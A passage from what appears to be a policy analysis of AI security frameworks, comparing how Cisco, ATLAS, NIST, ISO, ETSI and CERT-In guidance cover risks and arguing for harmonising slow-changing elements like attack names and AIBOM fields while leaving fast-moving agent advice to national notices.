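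Cisco sells AI security products and designed its framework around the gaps it found in the others, so its perfect score is unsurprising. The ratings are still useful as a list of things to check. For example, ATLAS received a "no" for systems with several agents and tools, so a bank that plans to use such a system could check whether that is still true of the current version.

Others who find gaps also tend to propose ways to fill them. Kiribuchi and colleagues criticise the overlaps in NIST's taxonomy and present a simpler catalogue. The 2025 paper that criticised ISO's AI management standard describes a "methodology void", because the AI Act, NIST's risk framework and the ISO standard all require or encourage organisations to assess risks but don't explain how. It proposes a taxonomy for doing so. The complaint is fair, but the scoring method in CERT-In's November 2026 guidelines partly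 addresses it.

The ratings in the coverage table above also depend on judgement. ETSI's standard would rate higher on evasion if its requirement to "withstand" adversarial attacks counted as a control, and most of the "testable" cells would change to "control" if a measure had to include a number to count as testable. The comparison would be more reliable if several people rated the same texts separately and published how often they agreed. It would be better still to compare organisations that follow different frameworks and count how many test attacks succeed against each.

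### One standard or many short guides

The case for harmonisation is strongest for companies that work in several countries. Suppose ten governments each ask the bank's vendor, in their own words, for a record of where its training data came from. The vendor's staff must read ten documents, work out whether the requests differ and write ten answers, and none of this makes the model safer. With a common standard, one record would do for all ten. Auditors could also rely on each other's work. India may have too few firms able to audit AI, so it would help if India accepted a test that a German auditor had already run on the vendor's model.

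Small countries would also benefit, because a new response team with a few employees can adopt an international standard much faster than it can write one.

But standards take a long time. Two years passed between the allied guidelines of November 2023 and ETSI's adoption of the standard that builds on them, and national standards bodies had almost ten more months to adopt it. National agencies can respond much faster. The Australian Signals Directorate published its notice on the gym-booking agent a day after ABC News reported the incident.

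A standard may also be out of date when it appears. ETSI's December 2025 standard cites the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, although NIST had published a new edition more than eight months earlier. The ETSI standard has no provision specifically about AI agents, and less than five months later the Five Eyes agencies published 30 pages on them. Standards are also slow to correct. The allied agencies' 2025 advice to dilute poisoned data with clean data began to look doubtful within five months. An agency can correct a web page in an afternoon, but changing the same advice in a European standard would have required another round of drafts, consultation and votes.

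Harmonisation can also spread a mistake. If every country had relied on ETSI's standard alone, none would have had official advice on when a person should approve an agent's actions. Guides written separately can fill each other's gaps, as CERT-In's and the allied agencies' do on the supply chain, but the bank then has more to read.

Governments can harmonise the parts of their guidance that change slowly and leave the rest to quick national guides. Attack names, AIBOM fields and incident report formats can stay the same for years, while advice on the latest type of agent needs frequent updates. A national team could still publish a one-page notice the day after an incident, but include the attack's ATLAS identifier, if it has one, and the number of the ETSI provision that would have limited the damage. For the gym, that would be provision 5.1.2-6, on permissions. Adding these references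 would take the team a few minutes, and a company in another country could then match the notice to its own controls without working out what the team meant.
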